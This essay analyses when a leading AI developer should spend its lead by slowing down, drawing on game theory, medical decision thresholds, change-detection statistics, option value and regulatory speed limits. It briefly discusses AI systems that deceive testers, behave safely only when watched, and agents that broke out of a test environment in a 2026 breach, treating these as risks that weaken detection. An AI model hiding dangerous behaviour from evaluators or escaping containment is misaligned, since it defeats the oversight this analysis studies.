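Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a larger catastrophe does not give a side more reason to wait, because both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it. Suppose deploying an AI costs 1 and has an even chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses 10. If there is no catastrophe, whoever deployed first gains 5 and the other side gains nothing. The side that deploys can expect 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = −3.5, while a side that waits as its rival deploys can expect −5. Going first is better by 1.5, although both sides would be better off if nobody deployed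 the AI. If each side would lose 100 instead, the two results are −48.5 and −50, and going first is still better by 1.5.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which both sides race towards an expected loss. This range gets wider as the potential catastrophe gets worse. If each side also believes its own AI is safer than its rival's, a worse potential catastrophe makes each side want to move even sooner.

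This argument depends on the rival deploying its AI whatever the other side does. If waiting persuades the rival to wait too, a side that waits can expect a payoff of 0 instead of −5, and the size of the catastrophe matters again.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can see and respond to what their rival does, and higher risk favors slowing down. At low risk, both firms race. At high risk, a leader does better by slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival never does. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one such case, a leader earns 0.3396 by slowing down against a rival that keeps racing and 0.3448 by racing too. This small difference is enough to keep the leader racing until it expects its rival to slow down in response.

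Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress for longer gains a larger advantage before its rival reacts, and so is more tempted to break an understanding. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that are too slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or that trust each other too little, may never stop, which makes disaster certain. The paper also quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if all their competitors paused too. If they meant it, their companies are closer to the case where the outcome depends on what firms expect of each other than to Tan's case.

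Other work on AI races is less directly about when a leader slows down. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that an industry split among more firms puts more of its resources into speed and less into safety. But each firm in their model divides its resources only once, so a leader cannot change course later.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Players who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe move less often, while those who had fallen behind kept choosing it. Players in a short game have far less at stake than AI companies, but the result gives some reason to slow down while the lead is still comfortable, because a leader that waits until its rival is close may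 by then be less willing to be careful.

### Why a late start might be enough

Waiting is less dangerous if AI systems fail visibly before they can do irreversible harm. The July 2026 breach fits this pattern, since it came to light, did little damage and led OpenAI to pause its training. Tan predicts that disasters short of extinction will not stop the race, because the prize for winning stays the same. One company's pause after one incident is weak evidence against this prediction, but it shows that a warning can change what a developer does.

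A developer who waits for a clearer warning before slowing down is relying on dangerous systems to keep failing in ways that people notice. A system that could deceive its testers might cause fewer visible incidents as it became more dangerous, and the developer could mistake the lack of incidents for safety.

Slowing down late also saves the lead for the months when AI is more capable, and the AI Futures Project argues that such AI can help with safety research and governing AI. The developer loses this advantage if it no longer trusts its systems enough to use them.

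Gradual progress would leave more time to decide. According to Gan, the group's median forecasts for the length of the takeoff period range from 9 to 18 months, but its forecasters also give a one-in-ten chance of a longer takeoff, lasting more than 3.6 years by one forecast and more than 15.5 years by another. In Gan's 36-month version, a leader pausing alone does best if it starts 14.8 months in, when the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent, compared with 87 percent if both countries race. In the 18-month version, the leader does best if it pauses immediately.

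Even in the slower version, the best time to start slowing down is still early in terms of capability. Gan's formulas imply that AI has covered only about 8 percent of the capability scale after 14.8 months, which is why the leader can wait more than a year.

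## How likely danger must be before the lead is spent

A developer that can't tell whether danger is present has to decide how likely it must be before slowing down makes sense. The answer depends on how much harm would come from slowing down unnecessarily and how much from failing to slow down when the danger is real. Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill, and their rule also applies to a developer with a lead.

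### The rule for a single decision

In the 1970s, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before treatment is better than no treatment. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) explains the rule in terms of four costs, one for each combination of a sick or healthy patient and a decision to treat or not. A developer with a lead faces four similar combinations, since the danger may or may not be real and the developer may or may not spend the lead.

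Call the probability that danger is present *p*. The cost of a miss, *M*, is the extra harm from carrying on instead of slowing down when danger is present. The cost of a false alarm, *F*, is the extra harm from slowing down instead of carrying on when danger is absent. On average, carrying on wrongly costs *pM* and slowing down wrongly costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Slowing down is better when *pM* is larger, which means when

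*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. If a miss is four times as harmful, the threshold falls to 20 percent, and if it is 99 times as harmful, to 1 percent.

When the costs are hard to put into numbers, Nixon and colleagues suggest working backwards from the probability to how lopsided the costs would have to be to justify acting. In one of their cases, a woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and only about a 6 percent chance of developing any. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly, and they think it would not be. By the same reasoning, someone who sees a 20 percent chance that danger is present and still opposes slowing down must believe that a miss is at most four times as bad as a false alarm.

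In this formula, *p* is the probability that danger is present now, which is easy to confuse with the probability that AI will ever cause a catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of whether self-interest would lead countries to stop racing, cites data from over 2,700 researchers, of whom 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on the largest scale. A developer cannot use these figures for *p* because they do not measure how likely danger is this month.

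*M* is also smaller than the full cost of a catastrophe, because it includes only the harm that slowing down would prevent. If a slowdown would achieve nothing, it isn't justified, however likely the danger is. Carlsmith makes a related criticism of advocates who would restrain AI even at a risk of 1 percent or less, without asking how fast safety research is reducing that risk.

The threshold also depends on whose costs count. A company bears all the lost revenue from a needless slowdown but only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe, so its threshold is higher than the public's. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator facing such a firm. They prove that a speed limit that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives gives the best worst-case result, even if the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned.

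### A lead that can be used only once

Suppose that using the lead to slow down prevents 60 units of harm if the danger is real, but slowing down causes 5 units of harm either way. A false alarm then causes 5 units of harm, and a miss causes 60 − 5 = 55 more units than slowing down would have. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 5/(5 + 55), or about 8 percent.

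A developer that slowed down each time the probability of danger reached 8 percent would be reacting to a false alarm about eleven times out of twelve. That is acceptable for an easy precaution that people can repeat, such as evacuating a building, but it is a poor way to use a lead that works only once.

Suppose, then, that a false alarm uses up the whole lead. If there is no danger now, there is a chance *q* that danger comes later and the developer recognises it in time. A lead saved for that occasion would be worth 60 − 5 = 55 units. If danger is already present, saving the lead gains nothing, because the developer has missed its chance. Slowing down now is therefore better when

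60*p* − 5 > (1 − *p*) × *q* × 55.

| Chance *q* that danger comes later and the developer recognises it | Probability of present danger needed to slow down now |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 1 | 52% |

This is still Pauker and Kassirer's rule, but the loss from a false alarm is now 5 + 55*q* instead of 5 because it includes the missed chance to use the lead later.

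How much higher stakes lower this threshold depends on *q*. If using the lead against real danger saved 6,000 units instead of 60, the threshold for *q* = 0 would fall from 8 percent to less than a tenth of a percent. For *q* = 0.5 it would fall only from 37 to 33 percent, because higher stakes also make a saved lead more valuable. However large the stakes, the threshold never drops below *q*/(1 + *q*). So if the developer has a good chance of recognising a later danger, the size of the catastrophe alone can't justify using the lead on a slim chance of danger.

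That condition may not hold. A developer might be 80 percent sure that danger will come later but have only a one-in-five chance of recognising it in time. *q* is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the threshold is 20 percent. *q* is smaller if AI systems can deceive their testers or if companies need months to act on a warning. A developer that doubts its ability to recognise danger should therefore slow down on weaker evidence.

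The threshold is also lower if a false alarm uses up only part of the lead. If half the lead remains and is worth half as much as the whole, the threshold for *q* = 0.5 falls from 37 to 25 percent. A developer can keep more of its lead by ending a slowdown quickly once the alarm turns out to be false.

Governments can use some epidemic restrictions only once, because they are too disruptive to keep up for long or to repeat. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* (Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller, 2021) models such restrictions. Imposing them at the first sign of infection delays the epidemic but hardly shrinks it, because almost everyone can still catch the disease when the restrictions end. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, many schools closed after the first observed infection, and the outbreak after they reopened was likely to be nearly as large as if they had stayed open.

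Di Lauro and colleagues recommend imposing restrictions early in an epidemic if better treatments or other measures are on the way, and otherwise saving them for later. The advice to act early applies to AI if safety researchers can use the time well. Waiting is harder to justify for AI, because late restrictions work in an epidemic when many people have already caught the disease and become immune, and nothing similar happens when developers let AI become more dangerous.

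### Evidence that arrives month by month

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but a developer's estimate changes with each test and incident. A branch of statistics called *quickest detection* deals with this problem by looking for the best moment to declare that something has changed. It began with quality control in factories. In the 1920s and 1930s, Walter Shewhart's method raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits, so small faults could go unnoticed for a long time. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements, a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). Poor and Hadjiliadis's textbook *Quickest Detection* (2008) treats the subject as a form of optimal stopping, with uses in finance, climate modelling and security.

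Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe the standard problem. Observations follow one known pattern until an unknown date and a different known pattern afterwards. An alarm before that date is false, and an alarm after it comes with a delay. In the 1960s, the mathematician Albert Shiryaev looked for the rule that minimises

probability of a false alarm + *c* × expected delay,

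where *c* is the cost of a month's delay compared with the cost of a false alarm. If the change has the same chance of starting in every month until it happens, the best rule is to raise the alarm once the *posterior probability* of a change, its probability given all the evidence so far, crosses a fixed threshold.

Suppose a developer believes there is a 10 percent chance that danger is already present, and a 2 percent chance each month that it begins. These numbers are invented. A month later, the probability is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 11.8 percent, even before the developer looks at new evidence. Now an incident occurs that is five times as likely if danger is present. The probability jumps to

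(0.118 × 5) / (0.118 × 5 + 0.882) ≈ 40 percent.

If nothing happens that month, the probability falls to about 6 percent instead, assuming a quiet month is half as likely when danger is present as when it is absent.

One incident is enough to cross the 37 percent threshold, but only because of the assumed factor of five. People can reasonably disagree about that factor for the breach at OpenAI in July 2026. Someone who thinks the breach revealed a dangerous disposition would choose a much higher factor than someone who thinks almost any capable agent would have escaped from such a poorly secured environment. On the second view, the factor is near one, and the breach hardly changes the probability.

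The posterior probability also determines how often alarms are false. If the developer's probabilities are accurate, an alarm at 40 percent is false 60 percent of the time. To limit false alarms to 10 percent of all alarms, the developer would have to wait until it was 90 percent sure.

Page's method doesn't require an estimate of when danger is likely to begin. The developer scores each month by taking the logarithm of how many times as likely that month's evidence is with danger present as with danger absent. The developer adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises the alarm when it crosses a threshold. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, note that a threshold of ln *γ* guarantees an average of at least *γ* months before a false alarm.

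With the invented numbers, a month with an incident scores ln 5 ≈ 1.61 and a quiet month scores ln ½ ≈ −0.69. A developer that wants to go at least ten years (120 months) on average before a false alarm can set the threshold at ln 120 ≈ 4.79. Three months in a row with incidents would just cross it.

This caution delays the alarm. Once danger is present, the alarm takes roughly ln *γ* / *I* months to sound, where *I* is the average monthly score under danger. The invented scores are consistent only if incidents occur in five out of nine months when danger is present and in one out of nine when it is absent. *I* is then about 0.59 and the delay is about eight months, almost half of an 18-month takeoff period. Shortening the guarantee from ten years to one would still leave a delay of about four months, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of *γ*.

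### How well this fits a lead

Much of this matches the developer's problem, because danger begins at an unknown date, evidence arrives gradually, and the developer can't fully take back its decision. Halme and Koivunen also describe a version that suits a lead better, in which a false alarm is worse the earlier it comes. Their example is replacing a machine part before it fails. A slowdown that begins a month before the danger may still be under way when the danger arrives, while one that begins two years before may have used up the lead by then. Under some conditions, the best rule for this version is also a threshold on the posterior probability.

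The theory assumes that people know what the evidence will look like once danger is present, and this assumption fits AI less well. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company cannot yet say in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. The policy also warns that AI systems may become able to manipulate the evidence about their own safety. If a dangerous system behaved exactly like a safe one whenever anyone was watching, *I* would be zero and the alarm would be no more likely to sound than for a safe one.

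Even a known pattern takes a long time to detect if it is faint. Veeravalli and Banerjee give an example in which the average of noisy data shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a graph, and the alarm comes about 500 observations later. A developer can collect more evidence by running many tests at once, but each additional test can also raise false alarms.

Developers also have no past cases to calculate error rates from. A factory can set its alarm using thousands of good and faulty products, but nobody has a record of AI systems that went on to take over. Models of pacing have the same weakness. Gan describes the figures in one of them as the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates. A posterior probability of 40 percent is therefore an informed opinion, and a developer can't promise that 60 percent of such alarms will be false. The developer can still write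 down in advance how much each kind of incident would raise its estimate, which makes an incident harder to explain away.

Shiryaev's formula also gives every month of delay the same penalty, but danger from AI may grow faster and faster. H. Vincent Poor, one of the textbook's authors, studied penalties that grow exponentially and found that the best rule adds a constant to the CUSUM score at each step. If the penalty doubles each month, the constant is ln 2. In the example, this exactly cancels the score of a quiet month, so quiet months no longer lower the total.

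The harm from delay rises even more abruptly if there is a point of no return. A delay that ends before that point may do little harm, but a longer one may make disaster unavoidable. Suppose the point comes three months after danger begins, and the CUSUM total starts at zero. The alarm then comes in time only if there is an incident in each of the three months, which has a probability of (5/9)³, or 17 percent. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases, but the developer would also be more likely to have already used its lead on a false alarm.

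### Is a miss always the worse error?

Many people who worry about AI would spend the lead even if the probability of danger were very low, because extinction, unlike a wasted lead, is permanent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.

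On Carlsmith's figures, this case is strong when delay is the only drawback of slowing down. Carlsmith assumes that civilisation faces an existential risk of about 0.1 percent a year from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Even if safe superintelligence would remove that risk completely, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. For people alive today, who have roughly a 0.75 percent chance of dying each year, the required reduction is still less than one percentage point. Suppose that a year of slowing down would reduce extinction risk by 20 percentage points if danger were present. In a single decision, slowing down would then be worthwhile for civilisation as a whole if the probability of danger were above 0.1/20, or 0.5 percent.

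But a false alarm can do more than cause delay. Once the lead is spent, a less careful rival may build the dangerous system first, and the resulting catastrophe would be just as final as one that followed a miss. Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". If the lead works only once and *q* is 0.5, the threshold in this example rises from half a percent to about 34 percent.

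Which error is worse depends on how much each raises the chance of extinction. The finality of extinction doesn't settle the question, since either error can lead to it. Carlsmith gives a hypothetical race between two countries in which the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Letting the rival win a race that your country would otherwise have won adds 10 percentage points, while rushing when both could have gone slowly adds 40. If a false alarm added 10 points and a miss added 40, the threshold for spending the lead would be a 20 percent chance of danger. The 10 points depend on the rival being less careful, which is plausible but hard to show.

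A country that narrows its lead by pausing for a false alarm might also be less willing to pause again. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a frontrunner pauses if it fears catastrophe and is very likely to win, but both countries race when they fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe.

In the example with 60 and 5, a miss is still usually the worse error. It loses 55 units, while a false alarm loses 5 + 55*q*, so a false alarm is worse only if *q* is above about 91 percent. Few developers could be so sure that danger will come later and that they will recognise it in time. But if the later danger is much greater, so that a saved lead would prevent 200 units of harm instead of 60, a false alarm loses 5 + 195*q* and is worse if *q* is above about 26 percent. A miss is therefore not always the worse error, although it probably is when the present danger is about as serious as any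 that might come later.

The argument for saving the lead is weaker if rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 29 percent if the leader pauses alone, but 6.7 percent if both countries pause for 24 months and keep the agreement. A joint pause therefore prevents more harm if the danger is real, and because the rival also stops, the leader uses up less of its lead if there is no danger. The two countries can justify pausing together at a lower probability of danger than the leader would need to pause alone, unless the longer delay is itself very harmful.

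## What a held lead is worth while evidence is still arriving

The rule for a lead that works only once compares using it now with saving it for a later danger. A developer can usually also carry on for a month, see what the next tests show, and decide then. Waiting may be worthwhile even if the developer's probability of danger is already above the threshold, for a reason economists explained in the 1970s in work on whether to cut down forests.

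### Why waiting can be worth something

Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a road through a forest and doesn't know how much people will value the forest in future. If it leaves the forest standing this year, it can still build the road next year, when it may know more about what the forest is worth, whereas felling the forest can't be reversed. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, found that the obvious method, comparing the forest's estimated average future value with the value of the road, is mistaken because it leaves out this difference. Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to having made the same mistake.

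In an example with invented numbers, the road will be worth 6 from next year on, and the forest will turn out to be worth either 10 or nothing, with equal chances. The road is therefore worth more than the forest's average of 5. But if the government waits a year to learn what the forest is worth, it can keep a forest worth 10 and build the road if the forest is worth nothing. On average it then gets (10 + 6)/2 = 8, which is 2 more than if it commits to the road now. It should build now only if having the road a year earlier is worth more than 2.

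These 2 units are the *option value*, the extra worth of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before making it. In Fisher's account it is

E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve]),

where E is the average over everything that may turn out to be true. Option value is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts can always ignore them and do what they would have done anyway. It also has nothing to do with disliking risk.

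Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applies the same idea to a firm deciding whether to build a factory whose cost it could not recover. Suppose the factory costs 900 and makes one item a year. The item sells for 100 now, and from next year its price will be either 150 or 50 permanently, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building at once brings an average profit of 200. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is worth about 341 today, so it should wait even though building at once is profitable on average.

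Fisher shows that the same formula applies to the forest and the factory. Postponing is valuable only if the firm will learn something in the meantime and can still act on it.

### When both choices are final

This principle gives simple advice when only one of the choices is final. Dixit and Pindyck's firm should be slow to spend money it can't recover, and Henry's government should be slow to fell a forest it can't replace. But a developer with a lead could lose options either way. Slowing down uses up a lead it can't easily regain, while continuing could take it past the point of no return. Keeping options open is therefore a reason to save the lead and also a reason to spend it.

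Climate economists faced this problem in the 1990s. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that cutting emissions sinks money into equipment that society may turn out not to need, which is a reason to wait for better information. But he also notes that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, which is a reason to act immediately. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both effects.

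Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) describes the same tension between polluting too much and investing too much. According to Pindyck's summary of an earlier Kolstad model (1992), if society can recover the cost of a climate policy, it should pollute less today the faster it expects to learn. If it can't recover part of the cost, uncertainty may be a reason to pollute either more or less.

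In one of Pindyck's examples, a policy costs $2 billion and permanently prevents 300,000 tons of emissions a year. If the future harm from pollution were certain, the policy would be worth adopting once a ton in the air did $16 of harm a year. If the harm per ton drifts unpredictably by around 20 percent a year, the threshold doubles to $32, and at 40 percent it rises to almost $60. The threshold is lower for pollutants that last longer, because their damage is harder to reverse.

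Greater uncertainty is a reason to wait in this example. But a policymaker who waits too long in Pindyck's model can still prevent all later emissions by adopting the policy, while a developer that waits too long may be unable to prevent anything. Saphores and Carr studied uncertainty about the environment itself and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They find that society should cut emissions immediately when the uncertainty is large enough, but they find no simple rule when it is small.

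Economists have also looked for general conditions under which the prospect of better information is a reason to keep more options open. Larry Epstein published a set of them in 1980. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet Epstein's conditions. They derived another condition that would be sufficient, so the principle may still hold for the climate, but we cannot assume that it does. One difficulty is that emissions are a matter of degree. A society that expects to know more in ten years may reasonably emit a little more now, because it can cut emissions harder later if the news is bad.

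Slowing AI is also a matter of degree and has the same two kinds of irreversibility, so appeals to option value can't settle whether to hold the lead or use it. That depends on how much would be lost with each irreversible step and how soon the evidence will arrive. Timing matters far more for AI than for the climate, because a month of emissions adds very little to the gas already in the air, while a month that falls late in the takeoff period could bring a large part of the total danger.

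### The worth of one more month

In the running example, slowing down loses 5 units of value, but it prevents 60 units of harm if danger is present. The chance that a saved lead proves useful later, *q*, is 0.5. If the developer thinks danger is 60 percent likely, spending the lead now is worth 0.6 × 60 − 5 = 31, and saving it is worth only 0.4 × 0.5 × 55 = 11.

Now suppose that in a month the developer will have a perfect test for danger. If danger is present, the developer slows down then and gains 55. If not, it keeps a lead worth 0.5 × 55 = 27.5. Waiting is therefore worth

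0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 27.5 = 44,

which is 13 more than spending the lead now. The 13 units are the *value of information*, meaning how much better one expects to do by deciding after seeing a piece of evidence instead of before. They come entirely from the cases without danger, where the developer would have wasted its lead.

But the month may also carry the developer past the point of no return. Let *d* be the chance that danger, if it is present, becomes irreversible in that month. The developer then gains nothing from its lead, so waiting is worth

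0.6 × (1 − *d*) × 55 + 0.4 × 27.5 = 44 − 33*d*.

This is more than 31 as long as *d* is below 13/33, or about 39 percent.

At *d* = 39 percent, a developer that waits would have a high overall chance, 0.6 × 0.39 or about 23 percent, of missing its last opportunity to prevent the catastrophe. Waiting still breaks even because the example assumes a perfect test and makes a saved lead very valuable. If the developer had no chance of using the lead later (*q* = 0), the test's only benefit would be avoiding a needless loss of 5 units, and the developer should wait only if *d* is below 6 percent.

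| Probability that danger is present | Highest *d* at which waiting for a perfect test pays, if *q* = 0.5 | The same, if *q* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 89% | 14% |
| 50% | 59% | 9% |
| 60% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 15% | 2% |
| 90% | 7% | 1% |

The limits fall quickly as danger becomes more likely, because the test is then less likely to prevent a mistake and a delay is more likely to be fatal. Below the 37 percent threshold for *q* = 0.5, the developer would continue anyway, so it loses nothing by looking at the test result first.

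Nobody knows *d*, but it probably rises over the takeoff period. If most of the danger lies in the last months, as Gan assumes, waiting for a good test would be an acceptable risk for a developer near the start of the period but not near the end.

### Tests that are sometimes wrong

Real tests are not perfect. If a test gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not danger is present, a bad result raises the probability of danger from 60 to 86 percent and a good result lowers it to 27 percent. That is below the 37 percent threshold, so the developer would save its lead after a good result. Waiting for this test is worth 34.8 if *d* is zero, only 3.8 more than acting now. Waiting stops being worthwhile once *d* is above about 14 percent.

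If the test is right only 60 percent of the time, a good result lowers the probability of danger to 50 percent. The developer would slow down whatever the result, so the test has no value and waiting for it only adds risk. In the example, a test has to be right about 72 percent of the time before it has any value.

The value of a test also depends on the kind of mistake it makes. A jumpy test detects every danger but raises an alarm in half of the safe cases, while a blind test never raises a false alarm but misses half of the dangers. The table gives the value of each if the month of waiting brings no risk.

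| | Developer who sees a 60% chance of danger | Developer who sees a 20% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpy test | 6.5 | 0 |
| Blind test | 0 | 5.5 |

When the probability of danger is 60 percent, the developer plans to slow down, so only a reassuring test result could change its decision. A reassuring result from the blind test lowers the probability only to 43 percent, which is still above the threshold for slowing down. At 20 percent, the developer plans to continue unless a test raises an alarm, but an alarm from the jumpy test raises the probability to just 33 percent, still below the threshold.

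People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about which tests are worth waiting for. A test that would otherwise detect danger won't detect it in an AI system that can deceive its testers. A developer that already thinks danger is likely should not postpone a slowdown to run tests that such a system could pass.

A developer can find out whether a test is worth waiting for by writing down beforehand what it would do after each possible result. If it would do the same thing every time, it should act now, unless the result could change somebody else's mind. A company that has already decided to slow down may still want a test result to show to its board, the government or a rival, because a slowdown that they all join prevents more harm than slowing down alone.

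### Learning by building and learning by waiting

So far we have assumed that the test arrives after a month, whatever the developer does. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption about forests, and call it *independent learning*. The assumption is often reasonable for a forest, since botanists can study the trees without felling them, but it fits AI less well because developers learn a good deal about more capable systems only by building them.

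Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* allows for both learning by building and learning by waiting. Building is risky because society cannot take back a larger system, and waiting delays the benefits. Evidence from each can also change how people interpret evidence from the other. A strange result from a small model may make sense only after a larger one has behaved badly, and a large model's side effects may take months to appear. A developer that quickly builds one larger model after another gets little of the evidence that takes time to emerge.

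In the example, a developer that waits keeps building and holds its lead, whereas in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, waiting means not building. A developer with rivals would lose its lead that way. If it halted training for a month to study existing systems, it would lose about a month of lead. The model leaves out this loss because it has no rivals. If danger is present, though, the month is not wasted, because the developer can do safety research at the same time.

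Economists who assume only one way of learning arrive at different advice. According to Koh and Sanguanmoo, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating transformative technologies* (2024), assume that society learns as time passes, whatever anyone decides. If that is right, society loses some early benefits by going slowly but no information, and it avoids exposing itself to a harmful technology before it knows better. Joshua Gans, in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), assumes that society learns about harms only if people adopt the technology. Society would then learn nothing about harms from a year without AI, so it has a reason to start using AI early and find the problems.

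To decide between these views, a developer can ask what it would learn in six months with training halted. It could learn a lot without a more capable model by examining the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment, building better tests for the same behaviour, and having outsiders check the results. But it could not find out whether the next model would be better at hiding that behaviour. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption therefore fits questions about existing systems, and Gans's fits questions about future ones.

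Gans's argument is about adopting AI, and people can adopt existing models more widely while developers pause work on more capable ones. It therefore supports using current systems more than it supports rushing to build new ones. Gans also considers liability, which makes companies pay for harm after it happens. Liability works well for mistakes that society can survive and correct, but nobody could collect damages after the point of no return.

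### Why a moving speed limit is a safe choice

A regulator that wants to slow a company down usually knows less than the company. Their interests also differ, because the company may gain more than society if the technology succeeds and bear less of the harm if it fails. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask which rule gives society the best result in the worst case, whatever the company privately knows and however reckless it is.

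The regulator first works out how fast it would advance the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows. It then makes that path a ceiling. The company may stay below the ceiling, where it pays no tax. The ceiling moves as the regulator learns more.

No rule can guarantee a better result than this, because the company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and the regulator then can't do better than follow its own best path. The ceiling also can't lead to a worse result than that path. If the company goes right up to the ceiling, society gets the path the regulator wanted. If the company stays below it, the company has probably learned something worrying or is waiting to learn more. Since the company is keener to advance than the regulator, anything that makes it hold back would have been an even better reason for the regulator to do so.

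A tax on development lacks this guarantee. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes how a tax can fail. As time passes without harm, the company becomes slightly more confident, and always just confident enough to continue, even though the regulator would stop if it held the same beliefs. This can happen when harm is rare but extreme, as with a man-made pandemic, because each month without harm looks like evidence of safety. The resulting harm has no upper limit. A ceiling prevents this failure because it stops the company however confident it has become.

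The speed limit is also the only one of these worst-case rules that the regulator never has a reason to replace halfway through, at least if the technology advances in a finite number of steps. This is useful because promises of future restraint are easily abandoned, as Anthropic's commitment to pause was.

The guarantee covers the company's knowledge and motives, but not the regulator's mistakes. If the regulator badly underestimates the danger, its ceiling will be too high. The regulator would also have to account for the lost lead when it chose the path, since a limit that binds only the leader lets rivals catch up. The rule is also less of a speed limit than its name suggests, because it caps the level a company may reach by each date. A company that has held back for six months may jump straight to the ceiling, and a large jump brings as much step hazard as many small ones.

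Slowing down also gives society time to make the technology safer, for example through safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if the regulator accounts for this extra benefit when setting the ceiling. They don't say how high the ceiling should be for AI, or who should set it.

### Preparing to slow down

A regulator needs good evidence to set a ceiling that moves with the evidence, and governments currently know much less about frontier AI than the companies do. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. Hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible laws take years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. They think the stakes justify a measure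 even if there is a 95 percent chance that the money is wasted.

Their proposals include reports from companies to the government, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, and better security against theft. Most would cost companies little. A reporting rule that the US government proposed under President Biden and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

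Winter and Bullock also want definitions that regulators can update. A California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind one of the best systems of the time.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has drawn up 23 preparatory measures in response to the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. It wants them to target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and cost little even if the danger never comes. They should also not put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. If pacing becomes necessary, the institute wants it to follow *if-then* rules. Experts would set risk thresholds for AI that automates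 AI research, and a company that crossed one would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to safety work or to wider use of existing AI.

Many of the measures would put the developer in a better position to choose. The institute would give CAISI, the government's testing center, at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside the companies. That should make tests more accurate. In the example, raising a test's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent increases its value from 3.8 to 8.4 units. A government with an agreed plan also needs less time to act after a bad test result.

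Other measures aim to lengthen the lead. The institute estimates that export controls have given the US about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and that tighter controls could raise this to well over a hundred times, adding several months to the capability gap. Stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models might add another seven. In the best case, the gap could grow from about eight months to more than two years, but that estimate is optimistic, and a single theft could undo the gain. The institute also includes new power stations and data centers among these measures, which may lengthen the lead but may also bring the dangerous systems sooner unless companies hold back.

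The institute also wants to make agreements easier to check. Power meters in data centers could help show what kind of work the chips are doing, and inspectors could rerun small samples of it. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on such methods. Without these methods, the institute warns, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because it is easier to see that a data center has shut down than to check what research it is running.

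All this is easy to support, which is also its weakness. A government can fund tests, commission plans and hold talks for years while companies carry on at full speed, and everyone involved can feel they are dealing with the problem. Meanwhile *d* keeps accumulating. In the example, a month of preparation adds as much to *d* as a month of waiting for a test, so preparation is worthwhile only if it improves the later decision enough to make up for that.

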